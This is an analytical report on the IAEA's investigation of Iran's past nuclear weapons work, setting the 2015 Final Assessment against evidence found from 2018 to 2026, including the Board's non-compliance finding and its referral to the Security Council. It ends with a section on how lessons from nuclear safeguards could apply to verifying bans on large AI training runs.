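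According to Findlay, the US government pressed ElBaradei in 2003 to use the word "non-compliance" about Iran, hoping that this would automatically send the case to the Security Council. France, Germany and the United Kingdom were negotiating with Iran and preferred to wait. The IAEA's lawyers advised ElBaradei that he could choose whether and when to report non-compliance, and that "breach" meant the same thing, so he wrote "breaches". Findlay says that by the time of the Final Assessment, the Secretariat had not used "non-compliance" about Iran or in any new case.

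The NPT has no equivalent procedure. The Congressional Research Service considers it unclear whether Iran has violated the treaty, partly because the treaty does not say who decides.

| Question | Who may decide | Position in December 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Did Iran breach its safeguards agreement? | The Board, on a report from the Director General | Yes, according to the 2005 finding on undeclared material and facilities; no finding on weapon research |
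| Did Iran violate Article II of the NPT? | No designated body; the parties could decide at a review conference, and each government can form its own view | The United States said yes in 2005 and later called the issue unresolved; no collective finding |
| Did the situation call for measures to protect international peace? | The Security Council | Yes, in resolutions from 2006 to 2010, whose requirements ended in January 2016 |

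The IAEA Board of Governors could have found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, but the evidence for a breach was thin. Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty came closer to describing what Iran was accused of, but the Board had no power to rule on it. Joyner thought this explained the Final Assessment's unusual vocabulary, since the agency had no legal standard for judging its findings on weapon research.

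### The bargain behind the resolution

The six powers had committed to seek to close the file before the contents of the Final Assessment could be known. Ensher told the Board that they had submitted the resolution "as called for in the JCPOA". They had concluded that deal on 14 July, a month before Iran handed over its written answers.

Iran had made final implementation of the nuclear deal conditional on an end to the investigation, according to the Jordan Times' *Iran says IAEA nuclear bomb probe now 'closed'*. The Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, December 4* quotes Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, as saying on 2 December that the way to full implementation "is paved only through closing" the case.

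Findlay lists the main physical steps Iran had to take to obtain sanctions relief: putting most of its working centrifuges into storage, converting the Arak reactor so that it could no longer produce much plutonium, and sending most of its enriched uranium abroad. None of these depended on whether Iran had told the truth about the AMAD Plan. Similarly, the Road-map required Iran to provide explanations by a certain date but did not require the IAEA to find them satisfactory.

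Under these terms, Iran had little reason to admit anything. A confession would not have brought sanctions relief any sooner, and it would have contradicted more than ten years of denials. Iran risked almost nothing by giving unhelpful answers, as long as they arrived on time. The powers may have found this acceptable because putting centrifuges in storage, unlike a confession, would limit what Iran could do next.

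Hibbs and Persbo had foreseen much of this in January 2014. They thought it very unlikely that Iran would admit to having lied, and sketched a compromise in which Iran would explain itself privately to the six powers, who would then persuade the Secretariat and the Board to accept the result. They also described two earlier cases in unnamed states. In one, the IAEA never determined how much enriched uranium a plant had produced. In the other, the state had not declared significant past plutonium production and withheld key data about its weapons work. Both times, the Secretariat and the member states accepted the uncertainty and moved on.

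Hibbs and Persbo call these decisions political, but add that the states' record of cooperation influenced them. That makes the decisions weak precedents for Iran, which had spent years refusing access and disputing the agency's right to ask. Iran had cooperated punctually under the Road-map, but only for a few months.

The Board's wish for consensus also made a finding on compliance less likely. According to Findlay, the Board usually tries for consensus first, and support for findings of non-compliance had declined steadily over the years. Even the 2005 finding on Iran had divided the Board, although it concerned undeclared nuclear material, where the law was fairly clear. A finding about research without such material would have needed the support of governments that doubted whether the IAEA should be investigating it at all. Russia and China were among the sponsors of the resolution to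 close the item.

Joyner suspected that the compromise had shaped the Final Assessment itself, and that the IAEA had consulted the parties and chosen wording acceptable to all of them. He offered no evidence of such consultations, and some findings were hard for Iran to accept, above all that it had modelled a nuclear explosive device. His suspicion is still understandable, because the title of Massoumi's (2015) interview with the former Iranian negotiator Seyed Hossein Mousavian, *IAEA Report Offers a Mutually-Acceptable Political Solution*, presents the political compromise as a merit.

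### The reasons governments gave

US officials argued that the Final Assessment contained nothing new to them. Secretary of State John Kerry said that it matched what the United States had long believed about Iran's past, and Ensher told the Board that it should come as no surprise after Iran's "long history of concealment, denial, and deception". If the United States already knew the facts, it lost little by ending the inquiry. This argument was weaker for Board members without large intelligence services, who depended on the IAEA for information about what Iran had done.

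Ensher also went beyond the report, saying that some weapon-related activities had continued "until at least 2009". This implies that they may have continued later, but the IAEA had written that it had no credible indications of any after 2009.

The second US argument, made by Kerry, was that the JCPOA prohibited a return to such work and that the Additional Protocol would put the IAEA in "a far better position" to pursue new concerns. This argument is strong for secret nuclear sites but weaker for computer modelling. Wider access in 2016 also could not recover what Iran had removed from Parchin in 2012.

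Australia also supported the resolution but was careful not to suggest that Iran had answered everything. Its representative, David Stuart, read out the main findings and highlighted the one on the damage to verification at Parchin. He called the resolution a further step on the path set out in the JCPOA and expected the Director General's quarterly reports to build trust. Australia and the United States both asked the IAEA to publish the Final Assessment.

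### Iran's written response

Iran sent its own assessment on 7 January 2016. In the text that the IAEA circulated, Iran noted that the Final Assessment does not mention Article XII.C, the Statute's provision on non-compliance, and cited this as evidence of its peaceful policy. This is very weak evidence, because the Secretariat had avoided the word "non-compliance" in its reports on Iran since 2003, including the report on which the Board based its 2005 finding. Its absence in 2015 was therefore to be expected whether or not Iran had complied.

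Iran also argued that its programme must always have been peaceful because the IAEA had found no credible sign that it had diverted nuclear material. This does not follow, because most of the work in question did not require diverted material. The agency stated that it had no credible indications of relevant activities after 2009, and Iran objected that this statement should have had no time limit.

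Iran's response rejected outright the findings that it had had a suitable organisational structure and had made a coordinated effort. It said any coordination had been among foreign agencies that falsified documents to incriminate Iran, and it cited Operation Merlin, in which US intelligence had passed flawed weapon plans to Iran. The operation is a reason to take forgery seriously in general, but the plans were meant to mislead Iranian engineers and are little evidence of where the alleged studies documentation came from.

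Iran described these disagreements as differences of opinion between experts, which the Road-map had allowed for. Araqchi, the deputy foreign minister, had denied that there had been any studies, but two weeks later the speaker of parliament, Ali Larijani, said that "such research and studies are the right of all IAEA members", according to The Iran Primer. Larijani was disputing the legal significance of the studies, so his defence was more useful than Araqchi's if they had taken place. Iran could use both defences only because there was no finding on compliance.

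### Critics on both sides

*U.N. Watchdog Decides to Close Nuclear Weapons Probe of Iran* (Murphy and Nasralla, 2015) reports complaints that the powers had given up a full examination of Iran's past for the sake of the political agreement. The Institute for Science and International Security said Iran's cooperation was "certainly not sufficient" to close the file. Chin and Lincy wrote that the Final Assessment did not settle how far Iran's capability had advanced or what Iran intended to do with it.

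These critics' concern was practical as well as moral, because inspectors who know which people, workshops and equipment a past programme used have a better idea of where to look for a new one. Without that knowledge, Section T was harder to verify. But four years of Board resolutions and sanctions since the 2011 Annex had not made Iran talk. Refusing to close the file would have kept up the pressure, but it would probably have ended the deal and might still have produced no answers.

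Other critics thought the IAEA should never have taken on the case the way it did. Joyner wrote that in 2015 the agency had to get out of a problem it had created for itself in 2011. In a report quoted at length in Arms Control Law's *My Iran Book Finally Done* (2016), former IAEA officials Robert Kelley and Tariq Rauf criticised the agency's use of intelligence. They complained that the IAEA had no transparent process for receiving or authenticating such information, and no established way of showing it to the accused state or the Board.

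Kelley and Rauf proposed a procedure like those of the organisations that verify the bans on chemical weapons and nuclear tests. The accusing state would present its evidence to the Board, the accused state would reply, and the Board would decide what to do, by a vote if necessary. The proposal had a partial precedent from 1993, when the United States allowed the Secretariat to show the Board classified satellite images of North Korea.

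Such a hearing would have answered Iran's complaint that it could not examine the documents, and it would have forced governments to say what they thought the evidence proved. The main drawback is that governments might have withheld information that the accused state would see. The Board's member governments would also still have been voting on a question that the safeguards agreement does not clearly settle.

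### What the Board gained and lost by giving no verdict

The Board gained unanimity and allowed the JCPOA to go ahead. The deal brought the Additional Protocol, the ban in Section T and strict limits on enrichment. The Secretariat kept its findings of fact, including those that Iran rejected, because no government had to agree to them before the Board could "note" them. The Board also avoided a vote in which a majority might have refused to call the work a breach. Other states could have cited that result as permission to do the same work.

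The disadvantage was that governments could interpret the outcome as they liked. The lack of a finding was easy to mistake for an acquittal, as Rouhani's speech showed, while US officials cited the Final Assessment as confirmation of what they had always said. Lawyers also drew conclusions that the Board had not. In December 2015, Katariina Simonen of the University of Helsinki argued in a post on Arms Control Law that EU sanctions were based on the assumption that Iran had a weapons programme, and that the Final Assessment had shown this to be false for the years after 2003. EU courts require a solid factual basis for sanctions, so she thought they should take this into account.

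The closure also affected the one formal accusation under Article II. In 2016 the State Department reported that the issues behind its earlier findings against Iran "had been resolved", according to the Congressional Research Service. The IAEA had learned little in the meantime about what Iran had intended before 2004.

The Board also left no rule for later cases. It declared that the JCPOA's provisions and the monitoring of Iran's commitments under it set no precedent, but it did not expressly say the same about closing an investigation because the steps were complete. Another government under suspicion could reasonably conclude that answering on time matters more than answering fully, and that clearing a site before inspectors arrive carries no separate penalty.

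Findlay thought the resolution "hardly let Iran off the hook". For Iran to get complete sanctions relief in less than eight years, the IAEA would have to reach the broader conclusion that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use, which would require looking into the past. Joyner pointed out that the JCPOA did not oblige Iran to seek this conclusion and that Iran could wait out the eight years. According to Arms Control Wonk (2015), some officials had opposed using the conclusion as a yardstick because they thought Iran's past was too murky for the IAEA ever to reach it.

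The broader conclusion concerns nuclear material, so the IAEA could use it to return to the questions about uranium but not to those about the detonators or the computer models. The agency's next investigation, which began in 2018, also concerned undeclared material. Iran nevertheless objected that the IAEA was reopening a closed file. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* calls this argument unconvincing.

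## How the 2015 conclusions compare with evidence found since 2018

On 30 April 2018, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu announced that Israeli agents had taken a secret archive of Iranian nuclear records from a warehouse in Tehran. He said that it contained about 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on compact discs, and that it recorded the AMAD Plan's work on a weapon. By comparison, the alleged studies documentation, much disputed before 2015, ran to just over a thousand pages.

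In a statement the next day, the IAEA (2018) did not mention the archive. It repeated the main conclusions of the Final Assessment, including that it had no credible indications of relevant activities after 2009. It added that it evaluates all the safeguards information it has but does not discuss this information in public.

The agency could hardly have evaluated 55,000 pages overnight, so the statement shows only what it had concluded in 2015. The statement also left out the 2015 conclusions about uranium, which later evidence has weakened most.

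### How the IAEA tested the new information

Mike Pompeo, the US Secretary of State, said that week that the documents were authentic. In June 2025 the Permanent Mission of Iran was still calling the Israeli material "fabricated data". Outsiders can learn little from either claim, because both governments had taken sides long before.

According to Albright and colleagues, the IAEA has a complete copy of the archive. The agency's comprehensive assessment of 31 May 2025, GOV/2025/25, does not mention the archive or say whether it is genuine, but it describes how the agency checked particular pieces of new information. The official Chinese text is the IAEA's *与伊朗伊斯兰共和国缔结的《不扩散核武器条约》相关保障协定* (2025).

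The agency held ground-level photographs of two unidentified sites. It located both by comparing the photographs with commercial satellite images, in one case using the distinctive shape of the mountains. Inspectors went there in 2020, compared the photographs with the terrain and the remaining buildings, and took samples. The laboratory found man-made uranium particles, meaning uranium that someone had processed. The agency also compared detailed test results for a batch of uranium metal, contained in its new information, with results that Iran had supplied in 2003.

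A photograph that matches a hillside shows only that someone took a picture there. The uranium particles are much better evidence, because a forger who invented nuclear work at an ordinary site would not expect inspectors to find processed uranium there. The test results would also be hard to fake for anyone who had not seen what Iran told the IAEA in 2003. These checks make it much more likely that the records of these activities are genuine, but they do not show whether the rest of the archive is.

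Iran's mission objects that the agency took its main claims from Israel, which the mission calls a "staunch enemy". The agency does not say who supplied the photographs. A source's hostility is a good reason to check its information before using it, but it does not explain the uranium particles, so Iran has had to explain those separately.

### Four sites on three different lists

The investigation concerned the cleared Lavisan-Shian site in Tehran and three places Iran had never declared: Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad. In 2019 the IAEA asked Iran about possible undeclared nuclear material and activities. The IAEA (2022) reported that it had given Iran detailed information to explain its questions, but Iran's mission denies this.

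Inspectors sampled Turquzabad in 2019. Iran refused access to Varamin and Marivan in January 2020 but allowed it after a joint statement that August. The IAEA (2024) lists these three as the sites where it found uranium particles. It took no new samples at Lavisan-Shian because the site had already been cleared.

According to Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025), the agency also concluded in 2025 that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan were part of an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s and used undeclared material in some activities. Separately, it concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and related activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad.

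| Site | Man-made uranium particles found | Part of the structured programme | Undeclared nuclear material and activities concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | Not sampled in this investigation | Yes | Yes |
| Varamin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Marivan | Yes | Yes | Not in this conclusion |
| Turquzabad | Yes | Not named; stored items from it | Yes |

The sites where particles were found are easy to confuse with the sites that were part of the programme. In *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* on 9 June 2025, Rafael Grossi named the sites with particles and then said that "these three locations" had been part of the programme. This wrongly includes Turquzabad and leaves out Lavisan-Shian. Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution* also puts Turquzabad in the programme.

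Turquzabad was a storage site, and the IAEA does not say that Iran did any weapon-related work there. At Marivan, the agency concluded that Iran had tested explosives and planned to use nuclear material, but it does not know whether Iran carried out that plan.

### Lavisan-Shian and the neutron sources

In 2015 the IAEA drew no conclusion about neutron initiators, and Iran had denied any work on neutron sources driven by an explosive shock. In 2025 the agency assessed that Iran had made small sources of this kind for testing, using natural uranium metal, at Lavisan-Shian in 2003. It also assessed that Iran had built them into scaled-down implosion systems, which it fired at least twice, on 15 February and 3 July that year.

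The investigation had started with signs that someone in Iran had drilled and processed a disc of uranium metal in 2003. The agency did not know where at first, but later identified the place as Lavisan-Shian. The IAEA (2025) assessed that Iran had processed the metal there "on at least two occasions".

Iran did not answer the agency's questions, so inspectors looked for the disc among the sealed material at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory in September 2020 and November 2021. They did not find it, but they could not rule out that Iran had melted it down and recast it, so the metal might have been in the declared stock all along. In March 2022 the Director General told the Board that the issue was "no longer outstanding at this stage", because the agency had no further means of pursuing it. The agency later stressed that this did not mean the issue was "resolved".

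The finding that Iran tested neutron sources therefore relies on documents, images and technical comparison. No inspector has seen one of the sources, and nobody can now sample the place where Iran allegedly made them. The Jerusalem Post notes that the agency gives dates for the tests but no location. The agency has better evidence about the metal than about the tests.

The agency concluded that an institute at Lavisan-Shian had about 10 kg of undeclared natural uranium metal in 2002 and 2003, and traced it to experiments at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory between 1995 and 2000. Test results in the agency's new information resembled those Iran had supplied for the laboratory's metal, and the metal also looked similar in pictures and videos.

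### How the uranium accounts stopped balancing

The agency's measurements support this conclusion. In 2014 it assessed that the gap in the laboratory's accounts was within measurement uncertainty, but it still had not accurately measured the amount of uranium in the waste. Its original figure for that amount came only from Iran's 2003 declaration.

In March 2022 Iran moved the material to its conversion plant at Esfahan and dissolved it, with IAEA inspectors monitoring. Iran declared 302.7 kg of natural uranium in waste and metal. Dissolving the material made the uranium much easier to measure, because a sample of a well-mixed liquid represents the whole batch.

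The tanks also contained natural uranium that had not come from the laboratory. Iran said it was left over from earlier work, which was common at the plant. The agency could tell the two apart because almost all of the laboratory's metal came from a single foreign shipment containing a trace of uranium-236, an isotope not found in measurable amounts in ordinary natural uranium. The uranium already in the tanks had no such trace, so it diluted the uranium-236 from the laboratory.

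An example with invented figures shows how this works. Suppose that Iran declares 300 kg from the laboratory, and the tanks also hold 300 kg after everything has dissolved. The totals agree. But if the level of uranium-236 in the mixture is only 90% of the level in the laboratory's material, then only 90% of the mixture came from the laboratory:

300 kg × 0.9 = 270 kg

The other 30 kg was already in the tanks, and the laboratory sent 30 kg less than Iran had declared. Weighing alone would not have revealed this.

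The IAEA found that the amount of uranium missing from the laboratory's accounts was far more than measurement uncertainty could explain. It did not publish the amount in its 2025 assessment, but wrote that Iran must have had more uranium metal than the roughly 10 kg the agency had linked to Lavisan-Shian. The agency could not tell whether Iran had used up the missing uranium, mixed it with declared material or still had it.

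Iran's mission replied that there could be no imbalance because the laboratory's material had been under IAEA seal until Iran dissolved it. But the seals support the agency's case. If nobody removed any material after 2003, the figure Iran declared that year, before inspectors applied the seals, must have overstated the uranium in the waste.

Iran had accepted part of the calculation in February 2024, when it sent corrected accounts that settled the discrepancy at the conversion plant but exposed the one at the laboratory. Iran withdrew the corrections on 2 October 2024. The agency wrote that it gave no valid technical reason for rejecting the measurements.

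### Four full-scale tests at Marivan

In the Final Assessment, the IAEA made no finding of its own on the large explosive experiment reported at "Marivan". In the 2025 assessment, it placed the site near Abadeh, in southern Iran, and assessed that Iran had carried out several explosive tests there in 2003. Four of them used full-scale hemispherical implosion systems, with at least one high-speed camera.

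Iran had also been preparing to measure neutrons in later tests. On 15 April 2003 it tested a shield meant to protect the neutron detectors from the explosion. The detectors' housing was identical to one Iran had developed at Lavisan-Shian, which links the two sites. The agency assessed that the detectors were meant to measure the output of the neutron sources, and that Iran planned to make more of those sources at Marivan.

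These findings contradict Iran's 2015 denial of any work on spherical or hemispherical systems. They also rebut the objection that the technology had other uses, because a munitions laboratory would have little reason to prepare neutron detectors for its tests.

Inspectors found less physical evidence at Marivan than at Varamin or Turquzabad. They detected particles of depleted uranium in a support area next to the test site. Iran suggested that the particles came from mining by another country there in the 1960s and 1970s. The agency noted that depleted uranium can also be used in neutron sources, but the particles do not show that Iran used it that way. The number and type of tests come from the photographs and other information that the agency has not published. In May 2023 the agency told the Board that this issue, too, was no longer outstanding.

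Iran said that bomb disposal staff had sheltered in the site's bunker while destroying old or faulty munitions. The agency found this "not technically credible" because people at a large outdoor site can protect themselves by standing far enough away. A bunker would still be useful to staff who wanted to stay closer, so the argument is weaker than the agency's wording suggests.

Inspectors could not enter the bunker when they visited in August 2020, and Iran demolished it within the next five months. Buildings in the support area had started to disappear in July 2019, immediately after the agency gave Iran its results from Turquzabad. According to Iran's mission, people looking for scrap metal had pulled down an abandoned building. Scavenging could explain the loss of an abandoned building, but it does not explain the timing or the removal of the bunker just after the inspectors had asked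 about it.

### The pilot plant at Varamin

The evidence about Varamin undermines the 2015 conclusions most directly. The IAEA assessed that Iran ran an undeclared pilot plant there from 1999 to 2003, which processed ore from the Gchine mine and converted it into uranium oxide. The plant may also have made small laboratory quantities of uranium tetrafluoride and uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in enrichment. Iran planned a larger plant to follow it, but the agency does not know whether Iran built one.

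According to the agency, the Physics Research Centre at Lavisan-Shian set up Varamin in 1997, and the site became part of the wider coordinated work in about 2000. Iran emptied the plant in late 2003 and early 2004 and demolished most of the buildings. The operators sorted what they removed into 13 shipping containers and classed five as "essential". One of the five held small cylinders for uranium hexafluoride.

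The sorting suggests that Iran wanted at the time to keep the option of using some of the equipment again. A government that only wanted to destroy the evidence would have had no reason to decide which equipment was essential. The labels do not show what Iran might have wanted the equipment for or whether it ever used any of it again.

Iran says it extracted sodium sulphate at Varamin until 2004, when the work stopped because it was uneconomic. The IAEA found no support for this in the environmental samples or satellite images. Iran's mission answered that failing to find sodium sulphate does not prove that nobody produced it. This is true in principle, but it does not explain the man-made uranium.

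The finding also bears on the old dispute about the green salt project in the alleged studies documentation. Iran now appears to have run secret conversion work during those years, even though it was building a declared plant at Esfahan. The agency does not connect Varamin with the flawed design in the documents or with Kimia Maadan, so the finding supports the documentation's general account more than any particular page of it.

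### The containers at Turquzabad

In September 2018, public reports named a warehouse site in the Turquzabad district of Tehran as a store for nuclear equipment and material. The IAEA could not confirm this at first. From early November, it saw signs of ground scraping in satellite images of the site, and its inspectors took samples there in February 2019.

The agency found several kinds of uranium at Turquzabad. Some particles of natural uranium had the same isotopic signature as the metal from the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory, which the agency noticed only after comparing them with samples from the 2022 dissolution. Other results matched those from Varamin. From these findings and other information, the agency assessed that Iran had kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment from the earlier programme at Turquzabad from 2009 until 2018.

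Some of the particles were low-enriched uranium, with up to 18% uranium-235, and the agency had no assessment of where they came from. The natural uranium from the laboratory and Varamin cannot explain them.

Iran first described the site as a scrap yard that might have received equipment from a declared uranium plant. The agency found that the particles lacked an impurity widespread at that plant. Iran then attributed the contamination there and at Varamin to sabotage. On 28 May 2025 it presented official documents in Persian, Western media material and printouts of two emails, which it said exposed a network of Iranians and foreigners.

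Sabotage is possible but would have been difficult. To leave the particles found at Turquzabad, a saboteur would have needed uranium with the same unusual signature as the laboratory's metal. An intelligence service might have obtained some from the original foreign supplier, but it would have had to do this years before the agency compared the particles with the metal. The agency told Iran that the information it had presented was not enough to change the agency's assessment.

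Footage from the site's security cameras might have helped settle the question. Iran said it had installed them only after the publicity on 27 September 2018, so they could not have filmed an earlier intruder. The agency said photographs in public sources, including Iranian media, showed the cameras before that date. Iran's mission denies that Iranian media published any such photographs and complains that the agency never showed it one. If the agency has the photographs, publishing them would be an easy way to test one of Iran's claims.

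Iran and the agency also disagree about what happened to the containers, and neither account explains what was in them. The agency assessed that some were dismantled at Turquzabad in 2018 but that others might have been moved away intact. Iran says it scrapped all of them, and in April 2025 it showed the agency a video of how quickly this could be done.

### Where the Institute's reading goes further

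The IAEA calls the programme "nuclear" and "structured", but does not call it a "nuclear weapons programme" or name the AMAD Plan. Albright and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Science and International Security, describe the AMAD Plan as Iran's crash programme to build a nuclear weapon. They criticise the word "structured" as misleading because they think the work continued after 2003 in a smaller and better hidden form.

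They also interpret Iran's plans for Marivan as preparations for a "cold test", in which developers fire a complete device with a substitute core to see whether it works. The agency does not use the term, but it describes the planned use of neutron detectors and says that components might have contained small amounts of nuclear material. This interpretation is reasonable, since a developer who has tested the explosives and neutron sources separately would want to test them together, but the agency has not said that Iran reached that stage.

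The Institute's most important additional claim is that Iran began the Fordow enrichment plant under the AMAD Plan to make weapon-grade uranium, and continued work on it in secret after 2003. Albright and colleagues criticise the IAEA for leaving this out, along with roughly 15 other major sites in the archive. The agency discusses Fordow only as a plant that Iran should have declared before September 2009, when it was already under construction. If the Institute is right, the secret programme included enrichment, the part of the fuel cycle that matters most for a weapon.

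The Arms Control Association called the 2025 assessment "not revelatory" and thought it added detail to a familiar story. That is fair for someone who already believed that Iran had a weapons programme before 2004, but it understates how much the IAEA's own position had changed, particularly on uranium.

### The statements of 2015 against the later record

The IAEA did not compare its 2025 findings with those in the Final Assessment. The table below compares them for the main statements. "Untested" means that the later investigation produced no evidence bearing directly on the statement.

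| Statement in 2015 | Evidence since 2018 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Iran had a structure suitable for coordinating the work, which was a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 | Three linked sites in a structured programme | Supported |
| Iran's initiation technology was relevant to a nuclear weapon | Four tests with full-scale hemispherical systems | Supported |
| The work did not go beyond feasibility and scientific studies and certain skills and capabilities | The same four tests; neutron sources built and fired | Weakened |
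| The Gchine mine could not have produced a substantial amount before 2006 | The mine supplied the Varamin plant, in unknown amounts | Weakened |
| No credible sign that Iran had diverted nuclear material for weapon-related work | About 10 kg of undeclared uranium metal, used for neutron sources | Contradicted |
| Any nuclear material available under the AMAD Plan would have been within the uncertainties of the accounts | A gap far outside those uncertainties | Contradicted |
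| No indications of an undeclared fuel cycle, beyond what Iran had declared late | An undeclared plant for ore processing and conversion | Contradicted for those stages; untested for enrichment |
| Some activities continued after 2003, but without coordination | Joint storage of equipment from 2009; no new finding on research | Untested |
| No credible indications of weapon-related activities after 2009 | Storage until 2018; no new finding on research | Untested |
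| Iran modelled a nuclear explosive device before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009 | None in the 2025 assessment | Untested |
| Iran's detonators had characteristics relevant to a weapon | None in the 2025 assessment | Untested |
| The evidence did not support Iran's account of the Parchin building | None in the 2025 assessment | Untested |

The 2015 statement about diversion may have accurately described the agency's evidence at the time but still given readers the wrong idea of what Iran had done. Uranium in a neutron source for an implosion test was not in peaceful use. However, the agency did not use the word "diversion" for the metal at Lavisan-Shian, and Iran's mission points out that no Director General has ever reported a diversion.

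A reader in 2015 would also reasonably have concluded from the agency's wording on the fuel cycle that no plant like the one at Varamin existed. The agency made an exception only for activities that Iran had declared late, and Iran has never declared Varamin. The wording could still be defended on the grounds that one pilot plant is not a complete chain from mine to weapon-grade uranium, and so is not an undeclared "fuel cycle".

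Whether the 2015 conclusion about feasibility studies still holds depends on what counts as acquiring a "relevant technical capability". If a full-scale explosive test counts, the conclusion is technically correct but gives little indication of how far Iran had got. Building components and firing them at full scale is normally called development. Still, the new evidence does not show that Iran had assembled a complete device or had any highly enriched uranium to put in one.

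The most important open question is still what happened after 2009. The containers show that Iran preserved parts of the old programme, which is different from working on a weapon. In 2025 the agency had no credible indications of a current structured programme like the old one, and the Arms Control Association notes that US intelligence agreed. The agency also mentioned repeated statements by former senior officials that Iran had everything it needed to make a weapon, which Iran dismissed as personal views.

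The later evidence weakened or contradicted only statements that put limits on what Iran had done, namely that there had been no diversion, no secret plant, no large quantity and no progress beyond a certain point. None of the findings that an activity took place has been overturned. This pattern is expected from an investigation with limited access, which can show that something happened much more easily than it can show that nothing else did.

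Iran's mission complains that the 2025 assessment contradicts the Final Assessment. It does on uranium, because it draws on better evidence. "Final" referred to the end of a procedure in 2015, so the agency was still free to correct a measurement that later turned out to be wrong.

Iran also argues that the Board closed these matters in 2015. But in their joint statement of August 2020, Iran and the IAEA referred to the Board's 2015 resolution and agreed that the new questions concerned only nuclear material and activities subject to safeguards. Iran therefore accepted at the time that the agency could pursue those questions separately from the matters closed in 2015.

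### The finding of non-compliance

The Board acted on the assessment on 12 June 2025, voting 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The IAEA resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), based the finding on Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully and in time over undeclared material and activities at several sites.

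The Board found that Iran's conduct during the investigation was a breach, but it still did not rule on the weapon research itself. It only noted "with concern" the agency's conclusion about a structured programme. This avoided the legal problem of 2015, because a duty to answer questions about uranium is much easier to establish than a ban on research, and Iran's answers were on record.

The Board also found that the agency was "not able to verify" that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons, and that the case raised questions for the Security Council. It put off formally reporting the case to the Council. Iran International cites diplomats as saying that such a report would need another resolution, as it had in 2005 and 2006.

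The resolution that found Iran in non-compliance is dated 12 June 2025, before any sites were bombed. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to admit inspectors to bombed sites, probably through confusion with a resolution of 10 June 2026. In that later resolution, the Board regretted that Iran had not remedied its non-compliance over the previous 12 months. The vote was 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access to* (2026).

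### The strikes and the referral to the Security Council

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, the day after the finding, and the United States soon joined. Inspections stopped completely. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA until its Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met, as the IAEA (2025) reported that September.

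On 9 September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections. The text is confidential. According to the IAEA (2026), Iran declared the agreement terminated on 20 November and had still not provided the reports and access the agency wanted for the damaged facilities.

On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* gives the result as 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Russia and China can veto Council action, so the referral is unlikely to lead to new measures there. The Council's earlier sanctions resolutions had already come back into force in 2025.

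By then the dispute over old uranium, including the natural uranium missing from the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory, was a smaller problem than Iran's stock of enriched uranium. Before the strikes, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, enough for 10 weapons if enriched further. The IAEA believed that more than 200 kg of this was at one site, but could not verify it.

The Arms Control Association reported in October 2026 that Iran was letting inspectors into some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but not the bombed ones. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". President Masoud Pezeshkian said on 24 September that Iran would accept verification only as part of a diplomatic agreement.

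## What the case suggests for judging past illicit AI training

The IAEA did not conclude until 2025 that Iran had used undeclared uranium metal in 2003. If governments banned certain AI training runs, the computations that produce AI models, inspectors might likewise have to judge years later whether a state had secretly carried one out.

No international ban of this kind is in force as of December 2026, but researchers have proposed several. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would prohibit training above a fixed number of operations, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27. Researchers in this field often borrow from nuclear safeguards in general, but the comparisons with the Iran case below are inferences unless attributed to a named source.

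A numerical limit on training would avoid the dispute over intent that complicated the Iran case. A run of 2 × 10^26 operations would break a limit of 10^26 whatever its purpose. The rule would still have to define a single run, because a developer could train a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and later train it with another 6 × 10^25, exceeding the limit only in total. One of the proposals has a separate limit of 10^23 for post-training, the further training of a model after its main run.

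### Checking what developers declare

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that the strongest nuclear verification systems had no known major failures, unlike the earlier safeguards that focused on declared facilities. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts from the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations. Inspectors must check that the declared computing was what the developer says it was, and that no other computing took place, whether on known machines or hidden ones. A violator needs only one gap, so the system is about as strong as its weakest part.

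To check a declared run, inspectors could repeat samples of it, an idea that Koopmanschap and Barten trace to a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the numbers that training adjusts (the model's weights). Inspectors later repeat some of the segments between neighbouring checkpoints, using the declared data and code, and see whether they get the same result. If 20 of a run's 1,000 segments are false, inspectors who repeat 100 at random have about an 88% chance of hitting at least one false segment.

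A developer could try to forge the records. Baker and colleagues describe attacks in which someone joins the records of different runs or invents training data that lead to the desired weights. To defend against these attacks, inspectors could require a random order for the data and test whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it saw most recently. Researchers have done only limited tests of these defences.

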